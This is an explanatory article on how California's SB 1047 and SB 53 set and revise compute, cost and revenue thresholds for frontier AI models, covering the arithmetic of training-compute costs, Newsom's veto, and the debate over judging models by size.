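# How California's SB 1047 and SB 53 Set and Update Their Thresholds for Frontier AI Models

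## How each bill decides which AI models it covers

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills about severe risks from the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Each applies only to models that took more than a certain amount of computation to train, and both start from 10^26 operations. They differ in what counts towards that figure and in what else must be true before the duties apply.

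The earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against unauthorized access, set up a way to shut it down fully and adopt a written safety protocol. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

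Its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), mainly requires disclosure. It concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review.

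### Training compute and the origin of 10^26

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Computers do this with a huge number of additions and multiplications, each of which is one FLOP (floating-point operation). Training compute is the total number of these operations, not the speed at which they are performed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, mistakenly gives SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". SB 1047 did use a speed to define a computing cluster, as machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that maximum speed, running at 40% of it, would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

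For a language model, the usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. By this estimate, training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2×10^26 operations. This assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only that fraction. If the same trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 6×10^24 operations.

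A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses this method to estimate that the larger of its two main models took 4.6×10^23 operations to train, based on about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's B200.

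The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told developers to report models above it to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before California enacted SB 53. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing the computation that models use after training, compares the order with the European Union's AI Act, which presumes "systemic risk" at 10^25, a tenth of that amount. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, classes training compute as a measure of cost that policymakers have used as a stand-in for capability, misuse risk or downstream harm.

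### SB 1047: operations and dollars

SB 1047 would have made a newly trained model a "covered model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. It also applied to fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on additional data. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. The operation counts would have applied until a state agency replaced them by regulation, from 2027. The dollar amounts would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, starting in 2026.

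The cost floor makes coverage depend on the rental price of chips. If a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and training achieves 40% of that, performing 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $139 million, which is above the $100 million floor. At $1.40 an hour, it costs $97 million, which is below it. The break-even price is $1.44 an hour.

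Rental prices in late 2026 are well above that. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 an hour from an index of actual transactions and a median advertised rate of $3.53. For the newer B200, *Thomson* uses a peak of 2.25×10^15, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the implied rental price at $9.52. The table keeps the 40% assumption throughout.

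| Chip and price | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative chip, higher price | $2.00 | 69 million | $139 million |
| Illustrative chip, lower price | $1.40 | 69 million | $97 million |
| H100, transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | 69 million | $190 million |
| H100, advertised median, October 2026 | $3.53 | 69 million | $245 million |
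| B200, implied price, November 2026 | $9.52 | 31 million | $294 million |

On these figures, the cost floor would exclude nothing today, because any run that passes 10^26 operations also passes $100 million. But both chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers now use for much of their training. If a developer still reached 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s would cost about $95 million at transaction prices. SB 1047 prescribed no method for converting operations into chip-hours and left the cost to the developer's reasonable assessment, so a developer near the threshold would have had some room to choose how to calculate it.

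If the price of computation fell, the $100 million floor would start to matter. A model would have to exceed both 10^26 operations and the number of operations that $100 million buys. With the H100 at 70 cents an hour and the other assumptions unchanged, $100 million buys about 2.1×10^26 operations, so the effective threshold would have doubled without an amendment. Inflation indexing would also raise the threshold. At 3% a year, the floor becomes about $116 million after five adjustments. The largest training runs would still qualify, but models just above 10^26 operations, which cheaper chips bring within reach of more developers, would no longer be covered.

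SB 1047's minimum cost for fine-tuning was much easier to meet. It was a tenth of the main minimum, while the compute threshold was three-tenths of the main one. On the same assumptions, an H100-hour would have to cost less than 48 cents for the minimum cost to exclude any model that met the compute threshold.

### SB 53: operations and revenue

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with no minimum training cost. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. A company that keeps improving one base model must therefore keep adding to the total, so a model that starts below the threshold can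 cross it later.

SB 53 places its duties on "frontier developers". A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test. Because intent counts, the law covers a developer from the start of a large training run. The developer must also supply the computing power, so a small firm that downloads a model trained with 3×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more is not a frontier developer, even though the resulting model has more than 10^26 operations behind it. Even a firm that used 4×10^25 operations to fine-tune the same model would fall outside SB 53. SB 1047 would have treated that firm as the developer of a new covered model, provided the original was a covered model and the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

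Revenue then divides frontier developers into two tiers. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set this threshold at $100 million, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The threshold does not rise with inflation, so over time companies that are somewhat smaller in real terms will cross it.

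Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new frontier model, covering details such as intended uses and restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against certain employees who raise concerns. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, include summaries of their risk assessments in the release reports, and send summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models to the state. Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Most of the requirements therefore apply only to companies above both thresholds, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) observe in *California Just Passed the First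 U.S. Frontier AI Law*.

### Two models under both tests

Training the trillion-parameter model described earlier on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2×10^26 operations. If a start-up with $50 million in revenue trained it with investors' money on H100s at $2.74 an hour, the computing power would cost about $228 million. SB 1047 would therefore have covered the model and imposed all of its duties, regardless of the company's revenue. If the price had been under $1.20 an hour when training began, SB 1047 would not have applied. Under SB 53, the start-up would be a frontier developer at either price, with the lighter set of duties until its annual revenue exceeded $500 million.

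In the other case, a developer uses 7×10^25 operations for a model's initial training and then 4×10^25 for reinforcement learning. SB 53 covers the model because both stages count toward its threshold, and their total of 1.1×10^26 operations exceeds it.

SB 1047 is less clear about whether it covers this model. The second stage exceeds the 3×10^25 operations required by the bill's fine-tuning test, but that test doesn't apply, because the bill defines fine-tuning as adjusting a model that is already covered (or a derivative of one), and this model was not covered after the 7×10^25 operations of its first stage. Coverage therefore depends on whether "trained" in the main test includes reinforcement learning. In ordinary usage it does, since reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters just as the first stage did. A narrower reading that excludes reinforcement learning has some support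 in the bill, which defines a developer as someone who performs the "initial training" of a covered model and prices the computing power at the start of training. But that reading would let a developer avoid the bill by moving computation from the first stage to the second, so the broader reading seems more plausible. No court had to decide, because the governor vetoed the bill.

### How many models are above the line

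Many developers do not publish their training compute, so counts of models above a threshold rely largely on outside estimates. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, identified 33 public models at or above 10^25 operations as of mid-2025. Only two had a numerical estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26. Several other models likely to exceed 10^26, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate. A later Epoch AI summary lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26, which brings the number of models with estimates above 10^26 to at least three.

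The true number in late 2026 is almost certainly higher. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range from about 10 in a conservative scenario to 80 in an aggressive one. Its central projection for the start of 2030 is over 200. The projection counts a base model and its later variants as one, but SB 53 requires a new report for each substantially modified version, so developers may have to report more releases than the projected totals.

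The individual estimates are rough too. Figures that Epoch AI labels "confident" should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30. Grok-3's estimate is among the firmer ones, and it would stay above the 10^26 threshold even if it were three times too high. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI gives a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, which spans the threshold. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by more than four for one model, DeepSeek-v2. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether SB 53 applies to a model near 10^26 operations, though errors of that size matter little for a run of 10^27.

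## SB 1047's plan to revise the thresholds by regulation

SB 1047's first compute thresholds would have applied only until the end of 2026, because nobody knew in 2024 whether models trained with more than 10^26 operations would be dangerous. From 2027, a state agency would have set the thresholds by regulation, subject to approval by a new expert board. The bill's final text sets out this procedure in proposed section 11547.6 of the Government Code.

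### The Board and the agency

SB 1047 would have established the Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency on January 1, 2026. The Governor would have appointed five of its nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, critical infrastructure cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would have appointed the other two members, with no particular background required.

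Board members could not have a financial interest in any entity the Board regulated. They also had to be free of outside influence, take instructions from nobody and avoid any incompatible occupation. These rules would have made the industry seat hard to fill, since anyone employed by a developer of covered models has a financial interest in it. The seat would probably have gone to someone from a smaller company, or to someone who had left a large developer and sold their shares. Members could serve for up to eight consecutive years, but whoever appointed them could remove them at any time, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that they be independent.

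By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Government Operations Agency had to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for newly trained models and for fine-tuning. The new definition had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, and to apply to models that pose a "significant risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harms. The agency had to take into account:

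- the computing power used to train covered models "identified as being reasonably likely" to cause or materially enable a critical harm
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government entities.

Executive Order 14110, the most obvious example of the second item, was revoked before the first deadline would have arrived. The agency could still have considered the European Union's 10^25 threshold as an international standard.

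The Board had to approve any regulation before it could take effect. It could block a new threshold but had no power to write one, and section 11547.6 sets no deadline for its decision and no procedure for resolving a disagreement with the agency.

If the agency adopted no regulation before January 1, 2027, the original thresholds of 10^26 and 3×10^25 operations would have stayed in force until it did. Read literally, the bill allows a period with no threshold in force, because the original thresholds lapse when the agency adopts a regulation, but the regulation takes effect only after the Board approves it. A court would presumably have treated adoption as complete only once the Board had approved the regulation.

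### How far the thresholds could move

The agency could change the numbers of operations, but changing the cost floors, apart from the yearly inflation adjustment, would have required a new statute. Since a model had to meet both conditions to be covered, lowering the compute threshold below the amount of computation that could be bought for the cost floor would not have covered any more models.

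At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours on the illustrative chip used earlier, enough for 7.2×10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 7.2×10^25, the law would have covered the models between those two figures. Lowering it further, to the EU's 10^25, would have added no others, because runs below 7.2×10^25 operations cost less than $100 million. A run of 10^25 operations costs only about $14 million, and would exceed $100 million only if the chip's price rose above $14.40 an hour.

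The bill set no comparable limit on raising the compute threshold. A training run of 10^27 operations costs about $1.4 billion at $2 per GPU-hour, so the cost floor has no effect at that level. If the agency had raised the threshold to 10^27, the bill would no longer have covered models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations. On Epoch AI's estimates, these include Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.

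The table gives the lowest thresholds that would have made any difference at several prices, again at 40% of peak speed.

| Chip and price per hour | New models: operations for $100 million | Fine-tuning: operations for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative chip, $2.00 | 7.2×10^25 | 7.2×10^24 |
| H100, 16-bit arithmetic, $2.74 | 5.3×10^25 | 5.3×10^24 |
| H100, 8-bit arithmetic, $2.74 | 1.05×10^26 | 1.05×10^25 |
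| B200, 16-bit arithmetic, $9.52 | 3.4×10^25 | 3.4×10^24 |

In *Guide to SB 1047*, a sympathetic reading of the near-final bill, the blogger thezvi concluded that the agency could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The argument relied on a forecast that by January 2027 a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million and one of 3×10^25 less than $10 million. At late-2026 prices, the first part of the forecast holds for an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic but not in 16-bit. The second looks wrong either way, since 3×10^25 operations cost roughly $29 million in 8-bit and $57 million in 16-bit. The agency would therefore have had some room to lower the thresholds, by at most a factor of three for new models and somewhat more for fine-tuning.

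That extra room would not have solved the problem legislators had in mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, questioned whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety when others could fine-tune it with nearly a third of its original training compute. It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, and a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's original training. If that training took about 10^25 operations, fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens would take about 1.5×10^17, or a few minutes on one chip. Because of the $10 million floor, the agency could not have set any threshold that shifted responsibility to whoever did such inexpensive fine-tuning.

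The original developer might not have kept that responsibility, although supporters assumed it would. Under the final text, a fine-tuned copy counts as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting error, and the agency could not have corrected it.

### Evidence from smaller models

The first item on the agency's list concerns only models that the law already covers. The agency can learn from it that a model trained with 3×10^26 operations is dangerous, but not that a model below the threshold, such as one trained with 5×10^25 operations, is dangerous.

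The agency could probably have used evidence about smaller models anyway. The section required it to take the three items into account but didn't limit it to them. Scientific literature was part of the general standard, and stakeholders could have submitted test results for models of any size. Opponents of a lower threshold would have had one argument from the text, that strictly speaking an uncovered model can't pose a risk of a "critical harm" because the bill defines the term as a harm that a covered model or its derivative causes or materially enables. But that reading would make the power to lower the threshold pointless, and courts would have had to construe the bill liberally to achieve its purposes.

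Getting the evidence to revise the thresholds would have been harder. Only developers of covered models would have had to test for critical harms and publish redacted audit reports, so the agency would have depended on voluntary disclosures and outside researchers for evidence about smaller models. Developers of covered models would have sent their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General, not to the agency that set the thresholds.

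The final list also leaves out models without hazardous capabilities, although a record of harmless models trained with 10^26 operations would be the best reason to raise the threshold. Before the June amendments, the bill called for guidance that considered covered models both with and without hazardous capabilities. Here too, the agency could have relied on the general standard to consider the harmless ones.

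### A yearly deadline and California rulemaking

California agencies normally make regulations under the state's Administrative Procedure Act, and section 11547.6 contains no exemption from it. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Why do agencies adopt regulations?* describes the steps. An agency drafts the text, a statement of reasons and an economic and fiscal impact statement. It then publishes a notice, and the public has at least 45 days to comment in writing. If the agency makes a substantial change that people could reasonably have foreseen from the notice, it must allow at least 15 more days for comment. A substantial change that they could not reasonably have foreseen requires another 45-day notice.

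The agency must respond to each relevant comment and submit the complete file to the Office of Administrative Law within a year of the notice. The office then has 30 working days to approve or reject the regulation. Approved regulations usually take effect on one of four quarterly dates. To take effect on January 1, a regulation must reach the Secretary of State between September 1 and November 30.

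One 45-day comment period, one 15-day period and the final review take about three and a half months in total, not counting time for drafting, answering comments or obtaining the Board's approval. For new thresholds to apply on January 1, 2027, the agency would have had to publish its notice by about mid-August 2026 even on this minimum schedule, and more realistically in the spring, a few months after the Board first sat. If the agency used the full year, about 14 to 17 months would pass between notice and effect, including the review and the wait for a quarterly date. The next yearly update would then be due before the previous one took effect.

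A yearly cycle was therefore possible, but only if the agency moved quickly each time. The regulation might have contained only two numbers, but both would have determined which companies had to comply, so the agency could have expected to answer many comments. It would also have had to issue auditing regulations and safety guidance every year, both of which needed the Board's approval too. At the recent growth rate of training compute, the largest models could have been several times bigger by the time a threshold took effect than when the agency proposed it. It is also unclear whether the agency could have met its yearly duty by keeping a threshold unchanged.

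### How the plan changed during 2024

Early versions of the bill would have updated coverage without a regulator. The version of March 20, 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing power that it could be expected to perform at least as well on common benchmarks (standard tests of ability) as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The effective threshold would have fallen as developers learned to get the same performance from less computation.

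The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, presents this test as an answer to concerns that more efficient training would soon make 10^26 inadequate. But the committee found the wording unclear and asked who would determine which benchmarks counted. Wiener had agreed to delete the words "in 2024", which would have made a large difference because 2024 models become easier to match every year, while the newest 10^26 models keep improving. The words were still there in June, when the Legislature removed the whole test.

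The June 5 amendment replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost floor. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes Wiener's case for focusing on "well-resourced developers" of the largest models. The performance test would have brought cheaper models under the law as efficiency improved, but with the cost floor, falling prices would have taken models out of it.

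At this stage the bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' certifications and issued guidance, including on how to tell whether a model was covered, but it could not have changed the thresholds. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed giving the division that power, and explained why the thresholds might need to be lowered or raised. A model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, which would justify a lower threshold. A higher one would be justified if models trained with 10^26 operations turned out to be harmless, and testing them all rigorously would make little sense once models a thousand times larger existed.

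The committee accepted that the division would then decide both whom the law covered and how strictly to enforce it, so it moved the division to the Government Operations Agency and placed it under a five-member Board. It also changed the fine-tuning threshold from 25% of the original model's training compute to a fixed 3×10^25 operations. The two thresholds are close for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but for one trained with 10^27, the old threshold would have been 2.5×10^26, about eight times the new one.

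The committee noted that the legislature might one day need to change the cost floor, if the price of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous. In July 2024, the law firm Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin* (2024) estimated that 10^26 operations cost approximately $100 million, which implies about $10 million for 10^25. On that estimate, the floor already excluded 10^25 models, so the division could not have covered any more models by lowering the main threshold, even though the committee had cited possible danger from 10^25 models as a reason for giving it that power.

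In August, amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, gave its power over the thresholds to the Government Operations Agency, and enlarged the Board to nine members. They also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. According to thezvi, Anthropic was behind many of that month's changes. Between June and the final text, the standard for setting the thresholds also changed from models posing the "greatest risk" to those posing "significant risk". The June standard was relative and would have favored raising the threshold as larger models appeared. Under the final standard, a 10^26 model that was dangerous in 2027 would still warrant coverage in 2030, however many larger models existed by then.

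### Objections and replies

Opponents objected to fixed thresholds and to the officials who would administer them. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and the law would have to change again. The day after the June hearing, Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, similarly argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that the new cost floor had the same flaw as the compute threshold. Midha also asked whether training costs included salaries, data and earlier training runs.

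The power to issue regulations was a reasonable answer to the complaint that the thresholds would become outdated, at least for the compute thresholds. Midha's question about costs was partly irrelevant because the bill counted only the cost of computing power, not salaries or data. It was less clear whether the bill counted earlier, abandoned training runs.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) predicted that the Frontier Model Division would have an adversarial relationship with developers, because it would have a reason to investigate their finances for unreported covered models. The letter also warned that a company would be regulated "in perpetuity" for a model that a competitor could train more cheaply six months later. The August amendments removed the division, but someone would still have had to check developers' cost estimates.

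The final bill still treated competitors unequally. If, between two identical runs, rental prices fell below the break-even point, the law would have covered only the first model. "In perpetuity" was an exaggeration, however, because the agency could have exempted the first model by raising the compute threshold.

Supporters' main reply to fears about official discretion was that the agency could not change the dollar amounts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the division's discretion "considerably constrained" and stressed that only the Legislature could change the $100 million floor. The favorable *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which describes the August version, makes the same point about both floors. This gave start-ups a solid assurance, because no regulation could have covered a model that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch. The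 agency would also have had to ask the Legislature to act if a $20 million model turned out to be capable of causing a critical harm.

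## Newsom's veto and the dispute over judging models by size

No agency used this procedure, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The bill had split the AI industry and California's Democrats. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) lists Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety and prominent AI researchers among its supporters, and Meta, OpenAI and Representative Nancy Pelosi among its opponents. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) called it "key to the debate" whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation used to develop a model or on the system's actual risks.

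### The objections in the message

Newsom wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill covered, but he gave no example. His complaint that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" depends on this claim, because that sense of security would be false only if models outside the bill posed serious danger.

Newsom also objected to the bill because it did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He thought it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. On this view, the bill would regulate a large model that answers customer-service questions but not a small one that helps run a power grid.

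Newsom also wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and a framework that could "keep pace with the technology itself". But he did not mention in his veto message that SB 1047 required a state agency to revise the bill's compute thresholds every year. He described the Board of Frontier Models only as a body to "oversee the development" of large models, and left out its power to approve new thresholds. Someone who knew the bill only from the message would assume the thresholds were permanent.

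The yearly revision directly addressed the worry that the threshold would not keep pace with the technology. It partly addressed the objection about evidence, since the agency had to reflect scientific literature, although the initial threshold of 10^26 operations would have applied first. It could have done little about dangerous small models, because the fixed cost floor kept the agency from covering models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. No revision could have met the objection about use, because a training run takes the same number of operations whether a hospital or a video-game studio ends up with the model.

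### Supporters' replies

In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI experts had helped to craft it. But expert support for the bill doesn't justify its particular threshold, and Hooker had pointed out that summer, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), that no policy gave a reason for choosing 10^26 over a smaller or larger number. Wiener also mocked the veto message's complaints that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both can be true, because a poor measure of danger would miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones.

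thezvi doubted that Newsom meant the objection about small models at all. Newsom had earlier warned of a "chilling effect" on small developers, and a lower threshold would only have made a veto more likely. thezvi suspected lobbying or political ambition instead. Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that month that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". Whatever the motive, size could still be a poor measure.

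thezvi's reply on use has more force. People can turn a sufficiently general model to almost any function, and once a developer has released the weights (the trained parameters), nobody can take them back. A rule about use can then only punish people after the harm, so the precautions have to come from the developer. This is persuasive for the harms that SB 1047 addressed, such as biological weapons. It is less so for closed models, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can still watch how customers use it and cut them off. It also has little bearing on harms like biased hiring, where the setting matters as much as the model. Newsom's concern with critical decisions and sensitive data fits those harms better than it fits mass casualties, so the two sides were partly arguing about different risks.

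The month after the veto, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argued that new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because these had consistently been the most advanced language models. Developers can also estimate training compute before a run starts, whereas nobody knows a model's number of users or demonstrated impact until after release. Testing every model for dangerous capabilities would avoid relying on size, but start-ups could not afford it. The article therefore favored using compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which models to restrict.

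It suggested a threshold between GPT-4's training compute and the amount expected for GPT-5, which regulators could raise if models of that size proved harmless. California's threshold of 10^26 operations may have been too high for this purpose. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 operations and GPT-5 took 6.6×10^25. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but if it is right, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025 fell below California's threshold.

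### The report that Newsom commissioned

In September 2024 Newsom asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how California should govern AI. Senator Scott Wiener's office quotes their task as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, which is close to the wording of the veto message. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, after receiving more than 60 comments on a draft, and took no position on any bill. The group accepted simulations, predictions and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harms that had already happened. It reasoned that people can know a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode.

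On thresholds, the working group's starting point was that the measure should fit the purpose of the rule. It compared four kinds.

| Measure | Example | When it is known | Working group's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | At any time | Generally undesirable |
| Cost | Training compute | Roughly, before training | Not to use alone; best as a first filter |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After training | Promising, but unclear which tests to trust |
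| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Promising, but developers may lack the data, especially for open models |

The objection to developer thresholds was that small organizations can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek had done, and that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have few employees by ordinary business standards. A headcount test could miss these developers and catch large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

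The case for compute was practical, since fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it in advance, and the companies that run data centers may be able to verify it. Verification matters because a law can fail when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, as the group noted of an earlier AI rule in New York.

The group noted several drawbacks to using compute: text, image and other kinds of models need very different amounts of it, more efficient algorithms would force frequent updates to the threshold, and compute does not measure how widely people adopt a model. It added that developers were shifting computation from training to when a model answers, and that training on other models' outputs made compute harder to count.

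The working group wanted legislators to provide for updating the numbers and for changing "the metrics altogether". SB 1047 would have allowed only updates to the numbers. As an example of changing the metrics, the group cited the EU's AI Act, which lets the regulator consider measures other than compute, such as benchmark results or whether a model has 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a risky model that the numerical thresholds miss. Commenters on the draft agreed that thresholds must change over time but disagreed about compute. Some thought it necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss it more firmly. The final version strengthened the criticism of using compute alone.

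### The 2024 argument over compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) had already argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* for using compute as a first filter. They reasoned that more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk. These correlations are imperfect. If each were 0.8, for instance, and each stage influenced only the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5. They therefore called compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and wanted it to trigger notification and testing, with the test results mostly determining which safeguards a developer needs. They accepted some precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers could drop any that proved unnecessary. SB 1047 relied on compute more heavily, since a covered model stayed covered even if tests found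 it harmless, unless the agency raised the threshold.

Hooker thought compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because a small model can make up some of the difference in compute by training on more text, and because these models were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. But Hooker's broader point that better data and training methods can substitute for compute doesn't depend on these comparisons.

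Much of the disagreement is about what a threshold is for. Compute is a poor predictor of how dangerous each model is, and Heim and Koessler did not claim it was a good one. A threshold used as a first filter can still work if it covers some harmless models, because testing will clear them, but it fails if dangerous models stay below it, because nobody has to test those.

### The 10^26 threshold and later evidence

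Events in 2025 gave some support to the claim that new dangers appear first in the largest models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites three warnings from developers that spring. OpenAI reported that its models, including o3, were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a need for them, and Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 gives no training compute for these three models, so it is uncertain whether they exceeded 10^26 operations. In April 2026, two other closed frontier models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the UK's AI Security Institute had observed. Their training compute is not public either, so the evidence from both years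 supports the claim that new dangers appear first in frontier models more clearly than the claim that they appear first in the largest ones.

Judging models by size is difficult because smaller training runs soon catch up with larger ones. The table pairs Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Release | Training operations | Score |
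|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0×10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used roughly a quarter of GPT-4's training compute and scored 22 points higher on a general index. It matched Grok 4, within the margin of error, with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. The estimate of Kimi K2.5's compute should be right within a factor of 10, and even ten times as much would be below 10^26 operations. It also matched o3's score of 147 nine months after o3's release. An equal score on a general index doesn't establish equal skill in biology, but it would be a good reason to test for it, which a 10^26 threshold doesn't provide. SB 1047's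 agency could not have covered Kimi K2.5 by revising the compute threshold, because the bill also set a $100 million floor on training cost. At $2.74 an hour for an H100, Kimi K2.5's training compute would cost about $11 million.

Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, can produce a capable model with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among the techniques that can keep capable models below regulatory thresholds. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 5×10^24 operations, using a trillion tokens generated by another company's trillion-parameter model, which took 3×10^26 operations to train. Generating those tokens takes about 2×10^24 operations. Even if a law counted those operations, the small model's total would be only 7×10^24, because the 3×10^26 was used in the other company's training run. The law would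 therefore cover the company that trained the larger model but not the developer that distilled it.

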